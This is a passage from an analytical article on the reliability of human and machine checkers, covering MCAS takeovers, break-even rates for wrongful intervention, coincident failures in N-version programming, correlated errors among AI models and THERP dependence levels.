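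MCAS operated during manual flight with the flaps retracted. It lowered the nose when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, went above a threshold. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but a false high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS, even though the other gave a different reading. On both flights, the left sensor read too high. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS started again five seconds later. They could disable MCAS with a pair of cutout switches.

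Boeing's safety assessment assumed, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that

- pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counteract it with the ordinary flight controls;
- doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength;
- they would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls;
- they would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised.

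Together, these assumptions implied that pilots would almost certainly complete all three steps of the takeover. On this basis, Boeing classified unwanted MCAS activation as "major", the second mildest of four categories. The category determines how strict the requirements for the equipment are, so optimism about the pilots also lowered those requirements.

Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator on only part of the failure. The test moved the stabilizer, the tail surface that MCAS controls, as MCAS would have, so the pilots could see the trim wheel turn and feel the nose drop. It did not include the false sensor reading that might cause this movement. On the real flights, the same bad sensor also triggered the stall warning, which shakes the captain's control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. A single fault therefore activated MCAS and made it harder for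 the pilots to work out what was wrong.

Three crews faced this fault, because the Lion Air aircraft had it on its previous flight too. The captain of that earlier flight used the cutout switches, turned the system back on, saw the problem return and cut it out again. The crew then trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight. On flight 610, the crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements over about six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. The FAA then issued an emergency directive telling pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. The switches appear from the flight data to have been on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

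Three flights with one recovery are too few to estimate r, the probability of recovery, but they are enough to reject the assumption that a trained crew would almost certainly recover. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. Because r depends on the particular failure and all its side effects, a test that leaves out the side effects measures a different r. If a designer assumes r is 0.99 and the true value is 0.50, unrecovered failures will be fifty times as common as expected.

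### Taking over from a machine that was right

The formula so far assumes that the person can only help, but a person who can overrule a failing machine can also overrule a working one. Sheridan and Nadler's collection includes the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany, in which a pilot followed air traffic control instead of the aircraft's collision-avoidance system.

Let w be the rate of wrongful intervention: of the cases that the machine had right, the share that the person turns into failures. Then

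R = R_M(1 − w) + q_M × r

The first term covers the cases that the machine gets right and the person doesn't wrongly override, and the second covers the machine's errors that she corrects. Suppose the foundry also lets its supervisor overrule the camera and put rejected castings back on the line. If she wrongly returns 5% of the cracked ones, she loses 45 of the camera's 900 catches and catches 50 of its misses, for a reliability of 0.905. If she returns 10%, she loses 90, and the reliability falls to 0.86, below the 0.9 that the camera achieves alone.

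The person breaks even when the cases she spoils equal the cases she rescues, or R_M × w = q_M × r. So

break-even w = q_M × r / R_M

| Machine reliability | Machine right, out of 10,000 cases | Machine wrong | Rescued at r = 0.504 | Break-even w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 504 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 9,900 | 100 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 9,990 | 10 | 5 | 0.05% |

A better machine leaves the person fewer failures to rescue and slightly more good cases to spoil. If the machine is right 99% of the time, a supervisor who rescues half of its failures but wrongly overrules it once in 100 good cases does more harm than good. Keeping r at 0.504 throughout the table favors the supervisor, since people tend to pay less attention when failures are rare.

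Telling the supervisor to be more suspicious can make the pair less reliable if the machine is already right most of the time. Suppose she starts to notice 90% of failures instead of 70%, which raises r to 0.648, but w also rises from 1% to 4%. The pair's reliability then rises from 84% to 87% with a machine that is right 70% of the time, but falls from 94% to 93% with one that is right 90% of the time.

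Not every unnecessary takeover counts towards w, because a driver who brakes a moment before the car would have braked anyway usually does no harm. Wang and Zhou found that takeovers were more likely when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead more aggressively than their model of human braking predicted. Some of those cars may have been about to fail, while others may have been braking later than the driver liked. We can't tell which from the recordings, because they don't show what the car would have done without the takeover.

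### When the two mistakes cost different amounts

The break-even above treats a spoiled case and an unrescued failure as equally bad. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a more general way to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their method uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the probability of a failure, and the harm from wrong decisions and the benefit of right ones. It assigns the job to whichever has the higher expected value.

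They ask who should do the task, not whether to add a supervisor, but the same reasoning extends the break-even. If an unrescued failure does C times as much harm as a wrongful intervention, the supervisor is worth having when w is below C × q_M × r / R_M. With a 99% reliable machine and C = 10, the limit rises from 0.5% to about 5%. That would suit a plant where a needless shutdown loses a day's output and a missed fault could destroy the equipment. If a wrongful intervention does more harm than an unrescued failure, C is below 1 and the limit falls.

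The consequences of a wrong decision can also change within seconds. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) analyses an engine failure during take-off. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed, called V1, and above it should continue and then make an emergency landing. Near V1, the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, understand it, decide, and start to slow down. Inagaki compares the expected loss from leaving the decision to the pilot with the expected loss from automating it, using a model that allows for false alerts and for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate.

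The best choice changed during the take-off. Well below V1, the pilot should decide. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate, because even a correct decision may come too late. In between, it depends on the situation. Inagaki also suggested replacing the message "Engine failure", which the pilot must interpret as stop before V1 and as go after it, with a direct instruction to go or abort. In experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, shifting authority between pilot and computer led to more accurate decisions than better displays alone.

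The computer can also be the backup. Inagaki describes a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when it predicts a collision with the ground. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does nothing more. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and pulls up itself. The same formula applies with the roles reversed. Now r is the chance that the computer saves an aircraft whose pilot has failed to react, and w is the chance that it takes control from a pilot who was flying safely and causes an accident.

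## Why human and machine fail on the same cases

In the foundry, the camera misses 10% of cracked castings and the inspector misses 20%. If their misses were unrelated, 2% of cracked castings would get past both. But some cracks are fainter than others, and a crack too faint for the camera to detect is often hard for the inspector to see too. This raises the joint failure probability above 2%, even if neither partner knows what the other decided.

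### How hard cases make failures coincide

Suppose 80% of the cracked castings have easy cracks and 20% have hard ones. The camera misses 2.5% of the easy cracks and 40% of the hard ones, and the inspector misses 10% of the easy cracks and 60% of the hard ones. These numbers are invented, but they keep the camera's average miss rate at 10% and the inspector's at 20%. Within each group the two fail independently, so the inspector misses 60% of hard cracks whether or not the camera caught them.

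| Out of 1,000 cracked castings | Number | Camera misses | Inspector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cracks | 800 | 20 | 80 | 2 |
| Hard cracks | 200 | 80 | 120 | 48 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 50 |

Only a fifth of the cracked castings have hard cracks, but these make up 80 of the camera's 100 misses. The inspector therefore misses half of the castings that the camera misses, compared with a fifth of all cracked castings. Both miss the same 50 castings, instead of the 20 expected if their misses were independent, so parallel reliability is 95% rather than 98%.

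To write this as a formula, let m(x) be the probability that the machine fails on case x, and h(x) the probability that the human does. Averaged over all cases, these are q_M and q_H. If the two fail independently on each case, then

P(both fail) = average of m(x) × h(x) = q_M × q_H + Cov(m, h)

where the covariance, Cov(m, h), is the average of (m(x) − q_M) × (h(x) − q_H). For an easy crack that product is (−0.075) × (−0.10) = 0.0075, and for a hard one it is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.0075 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.03, which takes the joint failure probability from 2% to 5%.

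The idea comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models how often such versions fail together. It treats the programmers as drawn at random from a large population, and defines the difficulty of an input as the share of that population whose programs would fail on it. If two programmers never communicate, the probability that both their programs fail on a given input is its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, this probability exceeds the square of the average failure rate by the variance of the difficulty. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so separately written programs almost never fail independently.

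The same calculation applies to two equally good inspectors. Each misses 10% of easy cracks and 60% of hard ones, and the variance of the miss rate across castings is 0.04. Both inspectors therefore miss the crack in 8% of cracked castings, instead of the 4% expected if their misses were independent.

It also reduces the value of adding more checkers. If failures were independent, adding a second inspector to the first and the camera would cut the escapes from 20 to 4. With easy and hard cracks, the second inspector cuts them from 50 to 29. Nearly all of those 29 are hard cracks, and a third inspector would miss 60% of them.

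### The same overlap as a correlation

Researchers often report overlap as a correlation. For two components that either work or fail, the correlation is the extra joint failure probability divided by the square root of q_M(1 − q_M) × q_H(1 − q_H). In the foundry that square root is 0.12, so the extra 0.03 gives a correlation of 0.25. A correlation of 0.3 would mean a joint failure probability of 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.056.

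In this example, a correlation of only 0.3 nearly triples the number of cracks that both partners miss. The highest possible correlation here is 0.67, because even if the inspector missed every casting that the camera missed, she would also miss 100 that the camera caught.

The same correlation increases joint failures by a much larger factor when failures are rare. Two components that each fail once in 1,000 cases would fail together once in a million cases if their failures were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, they fail together about 300 times in a million.

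### Partners with different weaknesses

The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the camera's hard cases are cracks hidden by glare, and the inspector can tilt a casting to remove the glare. The camera misses 40% of these cracks and 2.5% of the rest, as before, but the inspector misses only 5% of them and 23.75% of the rest. Their average miss rates are still 10% and 20%, but only 0.9% of cracked castings get past both, less than half the 2% expected if their misses were independent.

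*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions built with different development methods, each with its own pattern of hard inputs. It showed that using diverse methods lowers the probability that several versions fail at once. In principle, this probability can be even lower than if the versions failed independently, but only if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easier for another. If the same inputs are hard for both methods, their failure probabilities still have a positive covariance, however different the methods look.

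Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about using AI to write, defend and attack software, concludes that independence is a property of a pair. An inspector can be a good check on one camera and a poor check on another with the same miss rate, and the separate records of the inspector and the cameras don't show which is which.

Engineers try to create useful differences through design diversity. In *When Failure is an Option*, a study of redundancy in aviation, Downer (2009) describes several ways to do this. A manufacturer can let separate teams work without contact and hope that their designs differ, or it can require them to use different approaches. It can also make the components depend on different inputs, as when an aircraft measures its altitude by air pressure, radar and GPS. The foundry might replace its camera with an ultrasonic scanner, since glare doesn't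 affect sound. According to Downer, experiments suggest that diverse designs are safer than identical ones, but less safe than they would be if they failed independently. Different designs can still share a limit, as a 20-pound swan will damage any engine built to swallow 4-pound birds.

A partner that differs more from the camera can also be the worse choice if it is too unreliable. Suppose the foundry could buy a second camera of another make, with the same miss rates on easy and hard cracks as the first and independent of it on each casting. Then 3.25% of cracked castings would get past both cameras, compared with 5% for the camera and the inspector. The second camera has the same hard cases as the first, but it misses fewer of them than the inspector does. A second camera that missed exactly the same castings as the first would add nothing.

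### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Eckhardt and Lee had a model but little data. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The instructors told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that a shared test would not filter out shared faults.

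Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six never failed, and the other 21 were each right on more than 99% of cases. Yet on some cases eight programs failed at once. Even if all 21 had failed on 1% of cases, independent failures would produce such a case in only about one in 50,000 experiments like this one.

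The students, who had not copied each other's mistakes, gave surprisingly similar answers when a questionnaire asked which parts of the problem they had found hardest. The same team later traced most of the coincident failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometry.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed how much this proved about professional software. Most of the students had worked in computing for only a few months, and Knight and Leveson did not impose a development method on them. A stricter process might well have removed some of the shared faults. But it would also have made the programs more alike in other ways, and each program failed too rarely for careless work to be the main explanation. Hatton partly repeated the experiment with a different problem and did not find independence either.

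Hatton argued that the method was still worth using because several versions can be more reliable than one even when their failures coincide. This is compatible with Knight and Leveson's result. The foundry's pair catches 95% of cracks, which is less than the 98% that independence predicts but more than the 90% that the camera catches alone.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They used the original specification and combined five coding tools, 23 AI models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance cases. On a million random cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

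Changing the language or the tool did not reliably change the mistakes. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common fault was again geometric. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program needs the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle.

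Ron and colleagues still recommend the method because majority voting reduced failures. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, the average number of failures was 131, compared with 387 for a single program.

That average needs care because one very poor program produced more than half of all the failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. Also, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so any group with at least two of them can't fail. These are 10,296 of the 11,844 groups that had no failures. Voting therefore protects well against accidentally picking a bad program, but much less against a shared mistake, since two programs with the same fault outvote a correct one. The worst groups still failed on 419 cases.

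A larger study found a similar shortfall (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*). Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five solutions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five solutions came from one model, the share was 24%. Asking the models to reason step by step or to be unconventional barely changed how their failures overlapped.

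The overlap was greater on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's model if those cases vary most in difficulty. The independence calculation treats all the tests for a problem as equally hard, so the 44% also includes the effect of some tests being harder than others. It doesn't separate out the part of the shortfall that comes from the models having learned the same mistakes.

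### Other reasons for failing together

Hard cases leave the two partners independent on each casting. Other causes link their failures on the casting itself, and the formula then needs another term:

P(both fail) = q_M × q_H + Cov(m, h) + average same-case covariance

The last term is the amount by which the probability that both fail on a given case exceeds m(x) × h(x). It can come from shared inputs, shared training or procedures, or one partner seeing the other's answer.

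**Shared inputs and surroundings.** If the inspector works from the camera's pictures instead of the castings, a smear on the lens can hide a crack from both the inspector and the machine. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes several components fail together. In a well-known example from July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The other two engines still provided enough thrust, but fragments cut all three of the hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. Each system had its own pumps and fluid, and Downer notes that the industry had considered a triple failure impossible and did not train pilots for it. The crew regained some control by varying the power of the remaining engines, and some of the passengers survived.

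In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted once the aircraft had descended out of the ash. Multiplying the engines' failure rates gives the chance that all four fail at the same moment through their own separate defects, but here the ash stopped them all.

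A rare common cause can account for most joint failures. Suppose two components each fail with probability 1 in 10,000. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 1 in 100 million. If 1% of each component's failures come from a cause that disables both, that probability is at least 1 in a million, a hundred times higher. The next section explains the factors risk analysts use to adjust for this.

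**Shared training and procedures.** Two identical components that follow the same instructions can make the same mistake. In 1996 the guidance computer of the first Ariane 5 rocket produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. Its backup had run the same software on the same data and shut down for the same reason. People can also repeat a faulty procedure on several components. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 that lost oil from more than one engine because the same maintenance staff had left the sealing rings off all three.

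A person and a machine can share instructions in less obvious ways. If the foundry's written standard wrongly says that cracks shorter than 2 mm are harmless, the inspector and the camera will both pass castings with such cracks, even if they apply the standard correctly. The foundry may also have trained the camera on old castings that its inspectors labelled as cracked or sound. Castings with cracks that the inspectors missed would be labelled as sound, and the camera would learn to miss some of the same kinds of cracks.

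**Seeing the other's answer.** An inspector who knows that the camera has passed a casting may accept its verdict. Suppose she would have caught 50 of the camera's 100 misses by herself, but the camera's verdict changes her mind on 10 of them. Suppose the camera's flags also draw her attention to 10 cracks that she would otherwise have missed. She still misses 200 of the 1,000 cracked castings, but the number that both miss has risen from 50 to 60. The foundry could not detect this increase from either partner's miss rate.

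Ghanem proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that a reviewer's failures overlap more with the machine's when the machine's verdict comes first. An experiment in which the order made no difference would refute it. In studies that support it indirectly, people relied less on wrong AI answers if they had to commit to their own answer first. Asking the inspector to record a verdict before she sees the camera's would remove this cause of shared failures, but it would not help with cracks that are hard to detect or with a bad standard. Seeing the camera's answer may also lead her to look less carefully, which a later section covers.

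### How much AI models share their mistakes

There is now considerable evidence that AI models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each had chosen among the three wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, which answered questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

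Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

The 60% applies only to questions that both models got wrong. It is not the probability that one model fails given that the other has failed, so it can't go into the parallel formula. It does matter to anyone who uses disagreement as a warning, because two models that give the same wrong answer raise no warning and look like confirmation. The foundry's inspector and camera have only two possible verdicts, so they always agree when both miss a crack.

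Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure called error consistency, which corrects for the agreement that two accurate partners would have by chance. It is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. In the foundry with easy and hard cracks, both partners are right on 75% of cracked castings and both wrong on 5%, so they agree on 80%. Independent partners would agree on 74%. The error consistency is 0.06/0.26, or 0.23.

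Goel and colleagues extended the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities models assign to each answer. They applied it to 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Shared training data and methods remain plausible causes, but the comparison doesn't show which of them matter.

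A vote corrects fewer errors when the voters make similar mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. This is the parallel figure, which assumes that someone can always recognise the right answer among the 15. A majority vote can't do this when most of the models are wrong. Even the 98.4% shows that the models' errors overlapped. All 15 were wrong together on 1 question in 63, whereas if each had been wrong half of the time and their errors had been independent, this would have happened on about 1 in 33,000.

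*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models on 568 forecasting questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range between human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But 0.77 is high enough that asking all three models is not much better than asking one.

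### What these results do not show about people

All of these measurements compare one AI model with another, so they don't give the overlap between an AI and a person, which could be much lower. Two language models may have learned from much of the same text, using similar methods, while the person learned the job in a different way and can often pick up the object and look at it. As one sign of a difference, Ghanem notes that small changes to an image, designed to fool one classifier, can also fool other classifiers almost every time, but influence people far less, and only when they have very little time to look. But this evidence comes from deliberate attacks on machines, and an ordinary difficulty such as a faint crack affects both people and machines.

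There is less direct evidence that people and machines fail on the same cases. Geirhos and colleagues developed the error consistency measure in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. Goel and colleagues cite a later study by the same group that found an early trend towards more human-like mistakes in models trained on more data. If the trend continues, machines will become more accurate but, relative to that accuracy, less useful as a second check on a person. Breast screening, discussed in its own section below, is one field where researchers have tested people and AI on the same cases.

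On present evidence, a person is probably a more independent check on an AI than a second AI would be, but how much more depends on the task and must be measured. The 0.77 correlation between AI forecasters would be the wrong value to use in the foundry's formula, and an impossible one, since the foundry's two miss rates allow a correlation of at most 0.67. Assuming a correlation of zero because people and machines think differently would also be wrong.

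### Measuring the overlap

When some cracks are easy to detect and others hard, the foundry's coincident-failure ratio is 2.5, because 5% of cracked castings get past both partners instead of the 2% that independence predicts. It may be easier to understand the ratio as the inspector's miss rate on cracked castings the camera misses, 50%, divided by her miss rate on all cracked castings, 20%. Ghanem recommends this form for checking AI-written code, with the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own faults divided by the reviewer's miss rate on faults from an unrelated source.

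Ghanem also recommends reporting the ratio separately for each kind of fault. At the foundry, the ratio is 1 among the easy cracks and 1 among the hard ones, but 2.5 when the two groups are combined, so difficulty explains all of the overlap. If the ratio had been well above 1 among the hard cracks, the foundry would have reason to look for another cause that the partners share, such as a bad standard, although it might only need to divide the hard cracks more finely by difficulty.

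A pair can have a low ratio and still be unsafe. If the foundry received only castings with hard cracks, the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1, but both partners would miss the same 24% of them. Ratios from different tasks also cannot be compared directly, because the highest possible ratio depends on the failure rates. In the foundry it is 5. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, where failures were rare, the ratio was 3.7 for all the programs together and 155 for those written in Pascal, which had 419 coincident failures instead of the expected 2.7.

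A useful measurement is practical at failure rates like the foundry's. With 100 known cracks, we would expect two joint misses if the partners failed independently and five if the ratio were 2.5. Independent partners would still produce five or more about one time in twenty, so 100 cracks can't reliably separate the two explanations. With 1,000 known cracks, the expected counts are 20 and 50, which are easy to tell apart. If the foundry counted 50, the 95% confidence interval for the joint failure rate would run from about 3.7% to 6.5%.

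Showing that a rate is very low takes far more cases. For example, a plant may want to show that a person and a machine fail together on fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of no joint failure in n cases would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = 30,000. So the plant needs about 30,000 cases without a joint failure to support the claim at 95% confidence. When there are no joint failures, the number of cases needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate. If one joint failure occurs, the plant needs about 47,000 cases.

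Each of these cases must contain something to miss. If one casting in 100 is cracked, the foundry has to inspect 3 million castings to find 30,000 cracked ones. It could instead use castings with known cracks, but at a minute each the inspector would still need 500 hours, and she might work differently if she knew it was a test. The cracks also have to be as hard to spot as those in normal production. A perfect score on 30,000 easy cracks is almost no evidence of how well the team catches hairline cracks, where nearly all of the joint misses occur. The foundry also has to repeat the measurement when it changes the camera's software, because the new version may miss different castings.

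Testing is impractical for demonstrating the reliability that aviation requires. Downer gives the standard for critical parts of an airliner as no more than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With redundant components, engineers can test each one to a modest standard and multiply the results, but they also need to know how much the components' failures overlap. Measuring that overlap by testing two components together takes as long as testing any other single system. Analysts who need a figure that low therefore have to estimate the overlap from something other than a count of joint failures.

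## How risk analysts correct for dependence

Analysts who cannot count joint failures still need a better estimate than the product of the individual failure probabilities. They usually keep the first probability unchanged and raise the second to account for the first failure. For human errors, most use formulas from THERP, the method in Swain and Guttmann's handbook.

### THERP's five levels

Let p be the probability that a person gets an action wrong when no earlier action affects it. Swain and Guttmann call this the basic human error probability. If the person got the previous action wrong, the analyst picks one of five levels of dependence and replaces p with the matching value below. In the last column, the first error also has a probability of 0.001.

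| Level of dependence | Probability of the second error, given the first | With p = 0.001 | Both errors, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.001 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.051 | 51 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.144 | 144 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.5005 | 500 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

With high dependence, the joint probability is 0.001 × 0.5005, or about 0.0005. That is about 500 times the one in a million that comes from multiplying the two error probabilities.

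Each formula is a weighted average of p and 1:

P(second error, given the first) = a + (1 − a) × p

The weight a is 0 for zero dependence, 5% for low, about 14% for moderate, 50% for high and 100% for complete.

When p is small, the choice of dependence level affects the joint probability far more than p does. Suppose better training makes the second action ten times more reliable, so that p falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. With high dependence, the joint probability barely changes, because the second error still follows the first about half the time. Separating the two actions enough to reduce the dependence from high to low would cut the joint probability by a factor of about ten. The biggest jump is from zero to low dependence, which multiplies the joint probability by 51 when p is 0.001.

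In a longer sequence, the analyst adjusts each action's error probability only for the action just before it. In the handbook's example, three errors have basic probabilities of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005. If the errors were independent, the probability of all three would be 1.5 in 100 million, which Swain and Guttmann call unbelievably low for most human activities. With low dependence between the first two and high dependence between the last two, the probability is about 3 in 100,000.

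### Where the weights came from

Swain and Guttmann first tried weights of about 25%, 50% and 75% for the three middle levels of dependence, but thought the jump from zero to low was too large. They also tried a logarithmic scale, but considered the resulting joint probabilities too small. They settled on 5%, 15% and 50% because these led to "believable answers", and called them interim values.

Their earlier formula shows how much this choice matters. For the WASH-1400 reactor study, they had estimated moderate dependence by taking the geometric mean of the joint probabilities for zero and complete dependence. For two errors that each have a probability of 0.001, that gives a joint probability of 32 in a million, compared with 144 in a million in the later handbook.

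Yang and Park (2026) write in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that analysts have used the handbook's equations unmodified for over four decades. They point out that the weights have no documented technical basis and that the handbook recommended revising them when data became available.

Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from an experiment in which student operators raised the power of a simulated reactor from 2% to 50%. They used students because professionals rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. For each pair of actions, they took the trials in which the first action failed and found c, the share in which the second failed too. Rearranging the weighted average then gives

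a = (c − p)/(1 − p)

For the eight pairs they list, the estimates of a are between about 20% and 100%. But each estimate comes from only 12 to 16 trials, with one or two joint failures. The 20% estimate comes from one joint failure in the five trials where the first action failed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 72%. One of the two 100% estimates comes from a single student who got both actions wrong.

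All eight pairs had at least one joint failure, and a pair without any would have given an estimate of 0%. The list therefore can't show how strong dependence usually is.

The value of p is also a problem. Yang and Park could not measure it, because they assumed that earlier actions had already influenced every action in the experiment. They used 0.001, the standard value for an action in another method, SPAR-H. But the students failed the first action of each pair in 6% to 33% of trials, so 0.001 is probably much too low for them. If their true p for the second action were 20%, the estimate of 20% dependence would fall to zero, since failing the first action would not make failing the second more likely.

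Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and are adding data. So far, it shows how to estimate the weights from a simulator but gives little reason to replace the handbook's values.

### Choosing a level

The handbook has no fixed rules for choosing between low, moderate and high dependence. It advises analysts to use real data if they have any. Otherwise, they should assume more dependence when two actions are close together in time or space or serve related functions, or when the people doing them have similar training, status and responsibilities. An analyst who is unsure between two levels should use the higher one.

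Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with a man who fills in his own tax return and then checks it. If he immediately adds up the same column in the same way, they assume high dependence between the original error and the check. If he adds from the bottom up, they assume low dependence, since he could still misread a badly written 3 as an 8 both times. If he waits a day and starts again without looking at his earlier work, they treat the two sets of arithmetic as independent. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, they assume high or complete dependence even after a day's wait, because he will probably misunderstand it again.

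The level of dependence between two actions can differ by the kind of error. For example, an operator who always turns two neighbouring switches together will almost certainly forget both if he forgets one. Dependence is complete for forgetting, but he could still turn only one of them the wrong way.

Sometimes none of the five levels fits. In another of the handbook's examples, a technician calibrates three instruments with the same test equipment, which he has a 1% chance of setting up wrongly. If he does, he adjusts the first instrument to match it. When the second also seems to need adjusting, he has a 90% chance of becoming suspicious and finding his mistake. If he doesn't, Swain and Guttmann assume that he will adjust the third without question. The chance of getting all three wrong is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. They chose the 90% using their own judgement instead of one of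 the levels.

### How much a second checker is worth

Suppose a technician makes an error in 1% of jobs, and a colleague who checks the work is equally likely to get it wrong. If their errors were independent, 1 in 10,000 jobs would leave with an error. Swain and Guttmann call such independence "most unusual". With high dependence, the colleague misses about half of the technician's errors, so about 1 in 200 jobs leaves with an error.

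SPAR-H, a simpler method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2005, limits how much credit an analyst can give to additional checkers. The analyst must assume at least moderate dependence for the second checker and at least high dependence for the third, unless there is a compelling reason not to. Suppose everyone involved has a basic error probability of 1%, and the analyst assumes low dependence for the first checker.

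| People checking the job | Errors that remain, per million jobs | If all errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One | 595 | 100 |
| Two | 90 | 1 |
| Three | 46 | 0.01 |

The first checker removes 94% of the remaining errors, the second 85% and the third about half. This pattern is plausible, since each new checker has more reason to trust work that others have already approved. But it comes from the assumed levels of dependence, not from measurements of checkers. The next section covers experiments on double checking.

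### Whether dependence is the rule or the exception

Analysts disagree about what to assume when they have no specific evidence of dependence. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, describe THERP as requiring analysts to assume dependence unless they can justify independence. For SPAR-H, they recommend assuming independence unless the analyst can give a psychological reason for linking two failures. Appearing in the same accident sequence is not enough to make the failures dependent.

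THERP and SPAR-H disagree partly because they deal with events of different sizes. THERP deals with small actions, such as pressing a button or turning a switch, while SPAR-H deals with whole failures, such as a crew not restoring the cooling to a reactor, each of which can include many small actions. Errors on two switches on the same panel are more likely to share a cause than errors in two large tasks an hour apart. The THERP handbook is also less strict than this contrast suggests, because Swain and Guttmann usually assume zero dependence between the steps of a written procedure once the operator has started to follow it.

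Whaley and Kelly say that dependence between large tasks usually comes from a wrong belief that persists from one task to the next. A crew that misunderstands what is happening in the plant will probably get the next task wrong too, whereas an operator who understands the situation but presses the wrong button is no more likely than before to make a second error. New information can break the dependence, but only if it changes what the crew believes.

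Whaley and Kelly apply this to a real event at a reactor that was shut down. A relief valve opened and stayed open. The operators stopped the leak within 17 minutes, after about 2,000 gallons of cooling water had drained away. To assess how bad the event could have been, the NRC considered a sequence in which the operators first fail to recognise the leak and then fail to add water during the next 70 minutes. Whaley and Kelly assign zero dependence to the second failure because the pumps would start to fail as the water level fell, setting off alarms that they argue would force the operators to reconsider.

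That seems too confident. In Whaley and Kelly's own account, the operators might have missed the leak because they did not believe the instruments that showed the falling level. Operators who have dismissed one set of readings may dismiss the alarms too, and Whaley and Kelly accept that information has no effect if people explain it away. The alarms are a good reason to assume less dependence, but not necessarily none.

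The default matters most when analysts know little about the first failure. Whaley and Kelly say that their guidance works only if the analyst knows why the first failure happened, and that an analyst working with a plant's basic risk model is unlikely to know this. In such a model, if each of two errors has a probability of 0.001, assuming zero rather than low dependence makes the two together look 51 times less likely.

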